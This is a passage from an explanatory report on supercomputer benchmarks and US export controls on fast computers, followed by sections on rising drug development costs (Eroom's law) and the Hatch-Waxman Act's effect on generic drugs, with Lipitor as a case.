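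These prices also give a value for g, the yearly fall in the cost of a fixed capability. The price of a gigaflop/s fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year between the Cray-1 and Roadrunner, and by about 1.4 a year between Roadrunner and El Capitan. A buyer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would have waited about 11 years at the earlier rate and 13 at the later one, according to the formula for the follower's wait. These estimates are crude because they rest on a few contract prices that cover different things, but they are of the same order as the lags on the list. The price of a gigaflop/s also fell much more slowly than the cost of AI training, which researchers estimate falls by a factor of three or more a year, as better algorithms add to the gains from better chips.

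### Machines and work outside the ranking

Some of the fastest computers are missing from the list. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) remarks that China was known to have several machines capable of about one exaflop/s but no longer took part in the list. LineShine, built without American graphics processors because of US export limits, was therefore a surprise mainly because someone submitted it. Any hidden leader makes the measured lag too short. If a Chinese machine passed one exaflop/s in 2021, as reports at the time suggested, the lag for that score began a year before the American machine Frontier officially reached it in 2022.

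Some operators stay off the list for other reasons. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois never submitted its Blue Waters machine because its managers thought Linpack was a poor measure of how useful a machine is for science. Companies with private AI clusters have little to gain from the test, and *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes it as a distraction for them. A Linpack run can take up a whole machine for hours when paying customers or researchers could be using it.

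The complaint about usefulness is partly justified. In Linpack, almost every unknown appears in every equation, so a processor can do many calculations on each number it fetches from memory. Simulations of heat, fluids or structures usually produce equations with only a few unknowns each, and processors then spend most of their time waiting for data. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, who edit the list, discuss its limitations in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (2015). TOP500 now publishes a second ranking for such simulations, based on a test called HPCG.

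The fastest machines score far lower on HPCG than on Linpack. LineShine leads with 22 petaflop/s, 1% of its Linpack score. Japan's Fugaku, ninth on the main list, comes third with 16 petaflop/s, ahead of Frontier, which is three times as fast on Linpack. Fugaku reached that HPCG score in 2020. In the six years since, the best Linpack score has grown fivefold, while the best HPCG score has grown by less than 40%. For a scientist whose work resembles HPCG, the leading edge has advanced much less than Linpack scores suggest, and the widening gap on the main list is a poor measure of how far behind an ordinary cluster has fallen.

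Training a neural network does not require the 16-digit numbers that Linpack uses, and recent chips are many times faster with shorter ones. A third test, HPL-MxP, lets a computer do most of the work at low precision and then correct the answer to full accuracy. El Capitan leads this ranking with 16.7 exaflop/s, more than twice the score of LineShine, which comes fourth. The two rankings differ more further down. CHIE-4, an AI machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, was 21st on the main list in June 2026 with 0.135 exaflop/s. It came seventh on the mixed-precision test with 3.3 exaflop/s, 24 times its Linpack score.

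## The policy record: export limits on fast computers

Buyers of fast computers have often needed a government's permission as well as money. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee called CoCom to keep militarily useful technology out of the Soviet bloc, and until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sale to a communist country required official approval. Under President Gerald Ford, Control Data sold several Cyber machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries, but Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan cancelled a number of large sales.

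*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a study for the US government, found few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. According to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998), such cases could be kept rare because the machines were very large, only a few existed, and owners depended on the manufacturer's support long after the sale. After Japanese companies became serious competitors in the early 1980s, the US and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their export controls. Some buyers had to accept 24-hour surveillance of the machine and audits of the programs it ran.

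Officials could not track millions of personal computers sold through many dealers, and in January 1985 the US Commerce Department lifted export controls on models such as the IBM PC-XT.

### Limits that rose with the market

At first the American and Japanese governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a general limit of 160 million floating-point operations a second, the theoretical maximum of the Cray-1, then twelve years old. From 1991 the limits used a new unit, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A machine's rating depends only on its hardware. It combines the maximum speeds of the processing elements and adjusts for the length of the numbers they handle. One MTOPS is roughly a million floating-point operations a second, but the unit also covers other kinds of arithmetic.

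The table gives the main limits for sales to countries such as China and Russia. Most of the figures are from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Exporters needed a licence, or had to accept special safeguards, to sell any machine above these limits.

| In force from | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 |
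| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| February 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Ordinary machines kept exceeding these limits. By 1993 some engineers' workstations were rated above 195 MTOPS, so their makers had to follow rules meant for supercomputers. The 2002 limit matched the performance of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. New desktop computers in 2004 were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which put many office machines above the limit that had applied to Chinese companies until 2000.

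Between 1991 and 2002, the speed limit for computers exported to civilian buyers rose almost a thousandfold, or about 90% a year. The speed of the last-place computer on the TOP500 list rose at almost the same rate between 1993 and 2001. The limits therefore rose about as fast as the market, so they protected a relative lead but came to allow one previously restricted level of performance after another.

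A more basic problem with MTOPS was that it rated one machine at a time. A buyer could import several machines below the limit and link them into a cluster, as research groups in the United States were doing by the mid-1990s. In 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, concluded that this made the control system ineffective. The GAO was one of three bodies that called for an end to MTOPS around that time. In 2006 the United States switched to "adjusted peak performance", which counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, weights them by type of processor and gives the result in weighted teraflops. The change did nothing about clusters, and critics said the new unit was simply another measure of speed.

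### When a limit is useful

Goodman and colleagues proposed three conditions that must hold for an export limit to be worth having: some important military problems need a fast computer, some rival has the scientists and industry to use the results, and governments can control the machines. The first and third conditions put bounds on where the limit can be set.

The lower bound, L, is the speed of the fastest machine a rival can get anyway. The rival might build it, buy it from a country outside the controls, or obtain a Western model that is too common to track. The upper bound, A, is the lowest speed above L that some important military use requires. A useful limit, T, lies between them:

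L ≤ T < A

If T is below L, officials are trying to restrict machines that they cannot control. If T is above A, a rival can legally buy what it needs for that military use. If no important use requires more than L, no limit is useful.

The 7,000 MTOPS limit of 1996 shows how the test works. In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that one group of military uses, mostly in weapons research, started at roughly 7,000, and that another, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. A limit of 7,000 was therefore at the very top of the useful range. But they expected L to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, which would put the first group beyond control and leave a useful limit only between 7,500 and 10,000. They expected L to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put the second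 group beyond control too. The government kept the 7,000 limit until February 2000. By these forecasts, it would have failed the test about three years earlier.

The separate limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers failed from the start because it was less than half of L. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that officials could not explain how they had chosen it. The limit also did not stop an IBM subsidiary from illegally exporting 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, for which the subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

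GAO also disputed the test's most important number, saying that Goodman and colleagues had offered no empirical evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable and that their criteria were vague. For instance, they suggested that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units sold. GAO found that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above even 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

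Part of this disagreement was about the meaning of "available". GAO was counting foreign manufacturers, while Goodman and colleagues mainly meant American machines that passed to resellers and second-hand buyers within about two years of their launch. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), GAO's witness said that the Commerce Department had dismissed foreign availability as an outdated concept and denied that computers were a choke point for military production. The department's Bureau of Export Administration also said that events had confirmed the 1995 forecast, but it cited only the wide availability of machines above 2,000 MTOPS, a level well below the disputed range. GAO was right that L rested largely on judgement, which weakens any particular limit the test produces but not the reasoning behind the test.

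The value of A is also uncertain, because it depends on what else the rival has. Engineers designed the American F-22 fighter with a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, but a country also needs advanced factories to build such an aircraft. For nuclear weapons, a 1998 study by the US Department of Energy found that fast computers help most when a state has good data from past tests. China stood to gain the most. A state making its first, simple bomb could manage with personal computers, so no export limit on fast computers could have stopped it.

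In a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They had trouble finding military uses that were extremely important, were likely to interest a rival and still required computers that governments could control.

### India's Cray and the PARAM machines

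In the mid-1980s India tried to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. In November 1987 a minister, K. Natwar Singh, told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of parliament, that Washington would release the Cray XMP-14 but not the larger XMP-24. He added that the smaller model had identical processors and met India's needs. The usual story, that the United States refused, is less precise. It appears in *Supercomputing in India* by the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which India founded in 1988 to build its own machines.

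India started its own programme anyway. UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development organisation, attributes this to delays in getting the Cray and a firm belief that Indian engineers could do the work themselves. C-DAC aimed for a theoretical maximum speed above one gigaflop/s and chose a parallel design with many modest processors. It delivered the first machine, PARAM 8000, in July 1991. The processors were British-designed chips called transputers, so India replaced the American supplier without having to make its own chips.

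The project took 300 person-years and 370 million rupees, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993), when an advanced Cray cost as much as 300 million rupees. For little more than the price of one imported machine, India had a design it could build repeatedly. The design was still far from the leading edge, since the fastest machine on the first TOP500 list, in June 1993, scored 59.7 gigaflop/s.

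The United States also barred the use of Crays in Indian space and nuclear research. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reports that India's main nuclear research centre and a defence research group then developed their own supercomputers. C-DAC sold 30 PARAM machines, but Cray's return to the Indian market alarmed local developers. Vijay Bhatkar, who ran C-DAC, accused the United States of wanting to stop an Indian industry from developing. The developers' alarm suggests that the export restrictions had been protecting them from competition.

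Americans disagreed about what PARAM showed. After another Cray sale to India fell through, Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair a "horror story" for American business and nonproliferation, according to a press report reproduced by Cray History. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought India's need to build its own supercomputer "vindicates our policy".

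### The Chinese centres and LineShine

From 2015 the United States restricted exports to particular Chinese supercomputing organisations by putting them on the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply controlled goods to organisations on the list. The first were the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had used American processors and boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, both former leaders of the TOP500. In its Federal Register notice (2015), the government said it believed the machines served "nuclear explosive activities".

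The Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) added the computer maker Sugon and a computing institute in Wuxi owned by the Chinese military. Along with NUDT, they were leading China's effort to build exascale computers, which reach at least one exaflop/s. The same notice shows that the first listing had not stopped NUDT from buying under another name and from four other addresses. In April 2021 the government listed seven more organisations, including three chip designers and the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen (Federal Register, 2021).

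Five years later that centre's LineShine was the fastest computer on the TOP500. It has no graphics processors or other accelerators. Its LX2 processors, designed in China, have 304 cores each and run at 1.55 gigahertz. A Chinese network called LingQi connects them, and the operating system, Kylin, is also Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* reports that the processors are based on Armv9, an instruction set from the British company Arm.

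TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists LineShine with 13,789,440 cores, which works out to 45,360 processors. Each processor averages about 48 teraflop/s on Linpack, compared with 39 for each H100 in Microsoft's Eagle. This comparison holds only for high-precision scientific work, since the H100 is far faster with the shorter numbers used in AI. Harold says in *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs* that China reached first place through scale rather than efficiency at AI. Experts who spoke to Reuters for *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) saw the result more as a show of self-sufficiency than a measure of China's position in AI.

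### Delay, substitutes and the missing comparison

The best support for the view that export controls delay rivals comes from the Cold War. In 1991 a joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences found that Russian manufacturers could not yet match Intel's 386 processor, which was then in ordinary American desktops. CoCom's controls may have contributed to that gap, but so may Soviet central planning, and the record does not show how much each contributed.

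Others think controls mainly push rivals to make substitutes. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay about American technology controls since 2022, Triolo argues that restrictions sped up the development of Chinese alternatives. The timing in supercomputers only partly supports this. China's Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place in June 2016, used Chinese processors, but an earlier Sunway machine had already used them in 2011, four years before the first listings. Chinese engineers were already working on substitutes, though the listings may have brought them more money and a guaranteed customer.

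Controls can also have both effects. India had to wait and spend money to get computing power, but it ended up with an industry that no longer depended on American permission. Milhollin focused on the delay and expense, and Workman on the lost sales and influence. Whether the controls were worthwhile depends on how much the delay mattered and how long Washington could have used its position as supplier. Neither of them measured these.

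Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing what India would have done with an XMP-24, and what China would have done without the listings. Comparing restricted countries with unrestricted ones can't show this, because the United States chose its targets partly for what they could already do. It listed NUDT, for example, after NUDT had built two of the world's fastest computers. Restricted countries would therefore build more of their own machines than most others even if the restrictions had no effect. Japan shows that a country can also develop a strong industry without being a target, since its companies became world-class manufacturers while their government was a partner in the controls.

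Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The United States raised its limits because fast computers were spreading, so wider use under looser limits does not show that the looser limits caused it. The United States occasionally moved a country to a less restricted group, as it did with Romania in 2000 and Latvia in 2002, and these moves may be the closest thing to an experiment. But a country's group depended partly on its relations with the United States, and neither country was likely to build supercomputers.

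India's PARAM arrived less than four years after the United States withheld the XMP-24, and on paper it was the faster machine. The refusal therefore delayed India by at most about four years for work that divides well among many processors. The delay may have been longer for programs that do not divide well, because they would have gained less from PARAM.

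## Cost studies: why each new medicine became more expensive

Each generation of supercomputers delivered far more speed per dollar than the last, while drug research produced fewer new medicines per dollar. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research halved about every nine years, falling roughly a hundredfold overall. In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law. The name reverses "Moore", from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

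### Fewer new drugs for each research dollar

The measure divides the FDA's yearly approvals of new chemical and biological medicines by what drug and biotechnology companies spent on research. According to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, so the measure fell because spending grew. Meanwhile, many laboratory tools became much cheaper. The cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than the cost of computing.

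Counting approvals is a crude way to measure medical progress. It gives a vaccine that ends a pandemic the same weight as a drug slightly better than its predecessor, and an approval from the 1960s the same weight as one from today. Healthy years of life gained would be a better measure, but nobody can calculate them with any precision. Still, these problems can't easily explain a hundredfold fall.

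The decline in approvals per dollar stopped around 2010, and yearly approvals have since roughly doubled. Scannell describes a modest rise in approvals per dollar, partly because companies turned to rare diseases, so the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients. In a later interview, Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he says the ratio has been roughly flat since 2010.

### From one candidate to one approval

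Estimates of the cost of developing one approved drug range from about $500 million to nearly $3 billion. Much of the disagreement is about two costs added to what a company spends on the drug itself. One is the cost of candidates that fail. The other is the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up in research.

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) gives average costs and success rates for each stage of development. After laboratory and animal tests, a candidate enters phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety in about 50 people each. Phase 2 trials test a few hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials try to confirm this in larger groups. The table applies a simplified version of the paper's method to these averages, up to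 the day of approval.

| Stage | Spending on one candidate | Chance of approval on entering the stage | Spending per approved drug | Including an 11% yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | $11.8 million | 8.5% | $139 million | $336 million |
| Phase 1 | $7.1 million | 12.5% | $57 million | $106 million |
| Phase 2 | $21.0 million | 20.8% | $101 million | $159 million |
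| Phase 3 | $89.3 million | 57.8% | $154 million | $189 million |
| FDA review | $2.6 million | 88.3% | $3 million | $3 million |
| Total | $132 million | | $454 million | $793 million |

The average candidate costs only about $39 million, because most fail before the expensive phase 3 trials. But companies start nearly twelve candidates for every one that reaches the market, so they spend $454 million per approval. The return on capital adds $339 million. Sertkaya and colleagues also count trials after approval, and their own totals are $173 million for the successful drug alone, $516 million with failures, and $879 million with both failures and the return on capital.

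Early laboratory and animal tests make up 9% of the spending on a successful drug but 42% of its final cost, because companies also pay for these tests on every candidate that fails and wait longest to recover the money.

Failure also explains why some fields are so expensive. A successful cancer drug costs $85 million to develop, less than the $109 million for a successful drug against infections. But only 4% of cancer candidates succeed, compared with nearly 16% of candidates against infections. With failures and the cost of capital included, the cancer drug costs $1.2 billion and the drug against infections $379 million.

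### Why the estimates differ

| Source of the spending data | Drugs covered | Cost of capital | Mean per approval | Median per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential survey of 10 companies (2016) | 106 | 10.5% | $2.56 billion | Not given |
| Public filings of 47 companies (2020) | 63 | 10.5% | $1.34 billion | $985 million |
| Public filings of 264 companies, with trial records (2025) | 38 | 8.1% | $1.31 billion | $708 million |

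*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) gives the highest of these figures. Ten companies supplied the costs of 106 randomly selected drugs, and the researchers linked these to the costs of abandoned compounds. The average spending per approved drug, including failures, was $1.4 billion, or $2.56 billion with the cost of capital.

Cost estimates based on public filings are about half as high. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish their research spending, but large ones usually report a single total for all their projects. The filings therefore show the cost of individual drugs mainly at smaller companies, which may run cheaper trials. They did so for only 63 of the 355 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018.

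The assumed failure rate matters as much as the choice of companies. The median is $985 million if 13.8% of drugs entering phase 1 reach the market. It rises to $1.47 billion, and the mean to $2.06 billion, with a biotechnology trade association's figure of 9.6% and its rates for later phases. Lowering the cost of capital from 10.5% to 7% has a smaller effect, reducing the median to $849 million.

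The best recent estimate is probably from Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, because it covers large and small companies that account for about two-thirds of the industry's research spending. They compared each company's total research spending with its patient-months, the number of patients in its trials multiplied by the months the trials lasted. Each additional patient-month was associated with about $6,500 of additional spending. They then used the patient-months behind 38 drugs approved in 2019 to estimate what each drug cost. The median was $150 million, or $193 million with the cost of capital and $708 million with the cost of failed drugs as well.

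Mulcahy and colleagues recommend the median as a guide to the typical drug, because a few expensive ones raise the mean. Leaving out two of the 38 drugs lowers the mean from $1.31 billion to $950 million. But a company planning to develop many drugs has to cover the mean, because it will have to pay for the expensive ones too.

The consultancy Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) gives a newer figure, an average cost of $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, but it is less suitable for comparison. It covers only the 20 companies Deloitte follows, all among the largest spenders. It also depends on the number of drugs in late-stage development, so a drop in that number, such as the 4.6% drop in 2025, can make the cost per drug jump.

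### What industry data can show

DiMasi works at Tufts CSDD, a Tufts University research centre partly funded by drug companies, and a high estimate helps those companies defend high prices. The companies in the 2016 study volunteered their figures, and outsiders cannot check them. After a patients' group, the Union for Affordable Cancer Treatment, sent questions about the study, Tufts CSDD published the letter and DiMasi's detailed reply, which could explain the method but did not give readers access to the underlying accounts.

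But confidential records can trace spending on abandoned compounds, which public filings rarely itemise. They are also a better guide to the trend in spending than to its exact level, provided that any bias stayed about the same. *Cost of innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Hansen and colleagues, 1991) used a similar survey and found average spending of $114 million per approved drug, or roughly $230 million in 2013 dollars. The 2016 figure for the same quantity is six times higher. Between the team's second study, in 2003, and its third, the cost including capital rose by 8.5% a year above inflation. Eroom's law implies a rise of about 8% a year, so two different methods give similar rates, although they cover different periods.

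Mulcahy and colleagues found that the cost of a patient-month changed little between 2014 and 2019. If the cost per drug kept rising in those years, the reason must have been more patients, longer trials or more failures, rather than a higher price for the same research.

None of these estimates shows that a particular price is necessary. *Association of research and development investments with treatment costs for new drugs*, by Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues, found no association between what a drug cost to develop and what it cost to buy. They reasoned that the two should rise together if research costs justified high prices.

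### Old drugs that new ones have to beat

Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes for the long decline. Regulators became more cautious, especially after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects and Congress tightened the rules in 1962. Companies got used to solving problems with more money and staff, because returns were good enough to pay for them. Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and the rapid screening of huge numbers of compounds would improve a drug's odds of working in patients. Finally, new drugs have to compete with older ones, which Scannell calls the "better than the Beatles" problem because it resembles trying to sell new songs if every Beatles song were free and listeners never tired of them.

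Old medicines work as well as they ever did. When a successful drug's patent expires, copies often end up costing around a tenth of the original price, and doctors and insurers turn to them first. A new drug for the same disease must then work better, cause fewer side effects or help patients for whom the old one fails, so its value is harder to prove and it has fewer buyers. Companies move to diseases without good treatments, where a success would be worth more but candidate drugs fail more often.

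Trials cost more when a new drug has to beat an effective old one. Suppose 30% of patients recover without treatment and the first effective drug raises this to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 53 patients in each of two groups to detect the difference. If a second drug raises recovery to 65%, a trial comparing it with the first needs about 1,965 patients in each group, because the difference is only five percentage points. At the average of roughly $53,000 per phase 3 patient in Sertkaya and colleagues' data, the first trial would cost under $6 million and the second about $209 million. Regulators often accept a comparison with a placebo, which needs fewer patients, but insurers may still ask why they should pay more for the new drug than for the old one.

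In medicine, a cheaper trailing edge can directly raise the cost of the leading edge. Nothing quite like this happened in supercomputing, where a cheap cluster did not make the next record machine harder to build, and scientists always had larger problems for that machine to run.

Old drugs may also make failure more common. Scientists had good animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure, so drugs that worked in the animals usually worked in people. Those models led to effective drugs, and cheap copies then left little profit in looking for more. Research shifted to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the models are poor. *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a paper that Scannell co-wrote, argues that small improvements in a model's accuracy can matter more than testing many more compounds. At the costs in the table above, if better models doubled the share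 of candidates that pass phase 2 from 36% to 72%, the cost per approval would fall from $793 million to about $493 million.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* disputes the common alternative explanation that earlier researchers picked the "low-hanging fruit". It objects that people rarely define what counts as low-hanging, and tend to call a discovery easy only because somebody has already made it. On Scannell's account, another good blood-pressure drug might be no harder to find than before, but would be worth much less.

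The recent boom in obesity drugs fits this account, since older medicines for obesity were not very effective. Deloitte estimates that obesity drugs rose from 1% of the projected value of large companies' late-stage research in 2022 to 25% in 2025. This is weak evidence, however, because it is a single case and the boom also depended on a scientific advance.

Cheap copies of old drugs cannot have caused most of the early decline in research productivity, which had begun by the 1950s, because generics still filled only about a third of American prescriptions in 1994. Older drugs still under patent could also have raised the standard for new ones. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy*, a study of the 1984 law that made copying easier, suggests that policies favouring affordability may explain why approvals fell from 37 a year in the late 1990s to 23 a year in 2005–2009. But approvals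 then recovered while generics remained widespread, so generics cannot fully explain that fall. Competition from old drugs is a convincing reason for companies to leave diseases that already have good treatments, but nobody has measured how much of the hundredfold decline in productivity it caused.

### Small companies that start drugs and large ones that finish them

Spending on drug research is concentrated in large companies. Among the companies that Mulcahy and colleagues studied, the top 20 accounted for 74% of research spending and 81% of trial activity in 2019. They spent $4.7 billion each on average, compared with $140 million for the others. Large companies also seem to run trials more cheaply, since an additional patient-month cost smaller companies 38% more.

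Invention is less concentrated than spending. Deloitte found that 61% of the late-stage drugs held in 2025 by the 20 large companies it studied came from outside, through licences, acquisitions and similar deals. Some of these came from universities or other large companies, so the share that began in small companies is below 61%. But the figure leaves out drugs that small companies develop and sell themselves.

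The costs of each stage help explain this division of labour. On the averages above, a small company can take one candidate through phase 1 for about $19 million and through phase 2 for about $40 million. Phase 3 alone costs $89 million, so many small companies look for a partner or buyer before then. The buyer pays for the large trials and already has the staff to deal with regulators and sell the drug in many countries.

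There is little sign that research spending became more concentrated in the years Mulcahy and colleagues covered. Among the 146 companies with data for every year, their averages imply that the top 20's share of research spending fell from about 88% in 2014 to 81% in 2019. Part of this fall may be because they chose companies by their size in 2018, which favours small companies that had grown. The data also cover only six years, compared with sixty for Eroom's law, and leave out privately owned companies, which do a growing share of early research.

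Large companies keep much of the value even when they buy the invention. Drugs from outside made up 61% of Deloitte's late-stage total but only 43% of its projected value, so the average in-house drug was projected to be worth about twice as much as the average acquired one. In the interview with Lubroth, Scannell describes economic models in which the gains from some new research technologies go mostly to a few large companies further along the chain. An inventor who has a promising candidate but can't afford phase 3 has to sell to one of the few companies that can.

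## A change in the law: how the Hatch-Waxman Act made copying routine

Generic copies now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, while in 1984 they made up about a fifth of the drugs sold. Much of the change stems from a law passed that year, the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act after its sponsors, Senator Orrin Hatch and Representative Henry Waxman. The law gave the makers of new drugs more time without competition and made copying much easier once that time ended.

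### Off-patent drugs that nobody copied

Since 1962, companies have had to prove to the FDA that a new drug is effective as well as safe. For drugs already on the market, the FDA let other companies file a short application showing that their copy was the same as the original. It had no such procedure for drugs it approved after 1962. The original maker's unpublished trial results were trade secrets, so a company copying one of these drugs had to run its own trials, even though doctors had prescribed the drug for years.

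A copier could rely on published studies instead, but the FDA estimated that 85% of post-1962 drugs lacked adequate ones. According to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives (1984), about 150 of these drugs had lost their patents and still had no generic. Dyazide, a best-seller and the most widely used diuretic for high blood pressure, had been open to copying since its patent expired in 1981. The report called repeat trials wasteful, and also unethical because some sick patients would have to take a placebo when doctors already knew of a treatment that worked. The cost of repeat trials also left a copier little room to undercut the original's price.

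Copiers also had to start late. In April 1984, a federal appeals court ruled in *Roche v. Bolar* that a company had infringed the patent on a sleeping pill by testing the drug, even though it planned to sell its copy only once the patent ran out. Since testing and FDA review take years, the original maker in effect kept its monopoly well beyond the patent's expiry.

The original makers complained about losing years of protected sales, because their patents ran while they were still testing the drug and waiting for approval. A statement at the U.S. Senate hearing *Drug Price Competition & Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984* (1984) presented the bill as a response to two problems: Americans paid too much for off-patent drugs, and the American industry was losing its lead in innovation to European and Japanese companies.

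### The terms of the bargain

The Act's central change was the abbreviated new drug application, which lets a copier rely on the original maker's evidence that the drug is safe and effective. The copier must show that its version has the same active ingredient and is bioequivalent, which means that the body absorbs the ingredient at the same rate and to the same extent. Usually a few dozen healthy volunteers take both versions at different times, and researchers compare the amounts in their blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of copy to original must lie between 80% and 125%.

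The Act also overturned *Roche v. Bolar*, so a copier may now make and test a patented drug before the patent expires, as long as the work is for an application to the FDA.

In return, the original maker can recover some of the patent time it lost before approval:

extension = (years of human testing) / 2 + (years of FDA review)

The Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* gives the example of a drug that spends four years in testing and two in review, and so earns a four-year extension. No extension can exceed five years or leave more than 14 years of patent after approval. If that drug had 12 years of patent left at approval, it would gain only two.

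Original makers also received data exclusivity, which does not depend on patents. For five years after the FDA approves a new active ingredient, the agency cannot accept an application that relies on the original trials. The period is four years if the copier challenges a patent. Makers get three years for a new use or form of an old drug if it required new trials, but the exclusivity covers only that use or form.

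The remaining rules deal with patent disputes. The original maker lists its patents in an FDA publication called the Orange Book, and a copier must respond to each one. The copier can wait for the patent to expire, leave a patented use off its label, or challenge the patent by declaring that it is invalid or that the copy does not infringe it. The Act treats a challenge as an infringement, even though the copier has sold nothing, so that a court can settle the dispute before the copy goes on sale.

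If the patent owner sues within 45 days, the FDA generally cannot approve the copy for 30 months, unless the patent expires or a court rules against the owner sooner. The owner gets this delay without having to persuade a judge that its case is strong. The House version of the bill had proposed a delay of 18 months.

The first company to challenge a patent can earn 180 days in which the FDA approves no other generic application for the drug. Without this reward, few companies would want to go first, because a challenger that defeats a patent also opens the market to rivals that contributed nothing to the lawsuit.

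### Lipitor from approval to generic entry

The FDA approved Lipitor, Pfizer's brand of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, in December 1996. Its sales peaked at about $13 billion a year. The Indian company Ranbaxy filed the first application for a copy in 2002, and Pfizer sued over patents listed in the Orange Book, according to *Antitrust*, an account of the case by the law firm Carlson Caspers. The two companies settled in 2008, and Ranbaxy agreed to wait until 30 November 2011 to sell its copy, almost 15 years after Lipitor's approval.

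Two generics then went on sale for about a third less than Lipitor, according to *With new generic rivals, Lipitor's sales halved* (Johnson, 2011). One was Ranbaxy's, and the other was an "authorised generic", Pfizer's own pill sold under the label of another company, Watson. Pfizer's share of Watson's price was an estimated 70% (Medical Xpress, 2011).

Pharmacy customers who bought the generic version of Lipitor (atorvastatin) at first saved less than a third. For 30 tablets of 10 milligrams, a CVS pharmacy charged $150.99 for Lipitor and $117.99 for the generic, while a Costco charged $116.74 and $87.14, according to the public radio station WWNO (2011). Even so, generics made up 59% of atorvastatin prescriptions in their first full week.

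For six months only Pfizer, Watson and Ranbaxy could sell the drug. In *Generic Atorvastatin Hits the Market*, Husten (2011) predicted that its price would then fall to "pennies per day". The Associated Press (2012) expected it to fall to as little as a quarter of Lipitor's old price once other makers entered in June. Husten was right in the long run, since American pharmacies now pay a few cents for a generic tablet. The brand did not get cheaper, and NDC List's *Drug Pricing Lipitor* shows pharmacies paying $18.40 a tablet for one pack of Lipitor in January 2025.

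NEJM Journal Watch summarises a survey in which the number of adults taking brand-name Lipitor fell from 3.9 million in 2012 to 0.7 million in 2014, while the total number taking atorvastatin rose from 12.5 million to 15 million. Low prices probably contributed to the increase, though new guidelines in 2013 also recommended such drugs for more people.

### Generics before and after 1984

Lipitor was an unusually lucrative drug to copy. *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns*, Cook's 1998 study for the Congressional Budget Office, covers the whole market.

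| | Before the Act | In the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Best-selling off-patent drugs with a generic | 35% (1983) | Nearly all |
| Average wait from patent expiry to first generic | More than 3 years | Less than 3 months |
| Generics' share of tablets, capsules and other units sold | 19% (1984) | 43% (1996) |

The 35% figure leaves out antibiotics and drugs approved before 1962, which already had a short approval process.

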